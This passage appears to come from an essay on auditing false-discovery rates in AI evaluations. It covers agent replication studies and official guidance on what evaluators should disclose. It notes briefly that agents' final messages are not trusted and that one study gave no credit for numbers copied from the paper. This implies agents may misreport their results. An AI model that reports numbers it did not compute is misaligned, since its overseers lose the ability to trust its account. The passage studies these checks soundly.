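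The failures matter more than the exact rates. On average, failed attempts used only 29% of the computing budget, so most agents gave up early. The most common agent error, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An auditor who counted every failure as a false finding would have put the FDR at 59% or more for the first group of papers, even if every paper was correct. The auditor therefore has to count only completed reruns and report how many the agents didn't complete. If false findings are harder to rerun, excluding the incomplete reruns will make the estimated FDR too low.

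Newer systems may reduce these failures. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday on 242 tasks, each requiring it to recreate a figure that the team had removed from a paper. Faraday directs a second AI system that writes the code. On unfamiliar papers that apply AI to science, it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks, according to an AI judge. Each task had a limit of 60 minutes on a fraction of one graphics processor, so the agent often ran a smaller version of the experiment. Although this is reasonable for training an agent, it is a poor way to audit a finding, because a smaller test of a real effect is more likely to point the wrong way by chance.

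The auditor also can't rely on the agent's own account. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports twelve runs on four papers. It treats the agent's final message as insufficient evidence and keeps a record of each target and check. Salunkhe and colleagues had a separate language model trace each reported number to the computation that produced it, and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. The model's verdicts on which papers the agents had reproduced matched those of human graders reasonably well, with an agreement score of 0.82 out of 1.

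### What official guidance asks evaluators to disclose

NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices as voluntary and preliminary, and says they cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. Either statistic would help an auditor reconstruct p-values, but neither shows how many tests were run before the published one.

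ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post from Canada's industry department, recommends that evaluators state the purpose of an evaluation, its methods, the model and settings tested, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It doesn't cover how many evaluations the team ran or whether any results went unreported, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still publish only the best of 27 comparisons.

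*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes closer to what an auditor needs. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. It also says they should keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final testing, which would let an auditor count the attempts. They should adjust prompts and settings on one part of the data and report results from another. If they run the final test once and publish the result whatever it shows, the auditor can set ρ to 1. The document calls preregistration best practice.

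But that guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes red-team testing, studies of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and human uplift trials, which together make up much of safety evaluation. It is also less specific about who should see the records than about keeping them.

Secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the counts. ISED reasonably advises evaluators not to publish jailbreak methods or dangerous test questions, and suggests sharing sensitive details only with trusted parties. But an evaluator can report how many comparisons it ran without revealing any methods or questions. It could add five figures to any report: the total number of tests, the number with p-values below 0.025, the number with p-values between 0.025 and 0.05, and the number published from each of those two groups.
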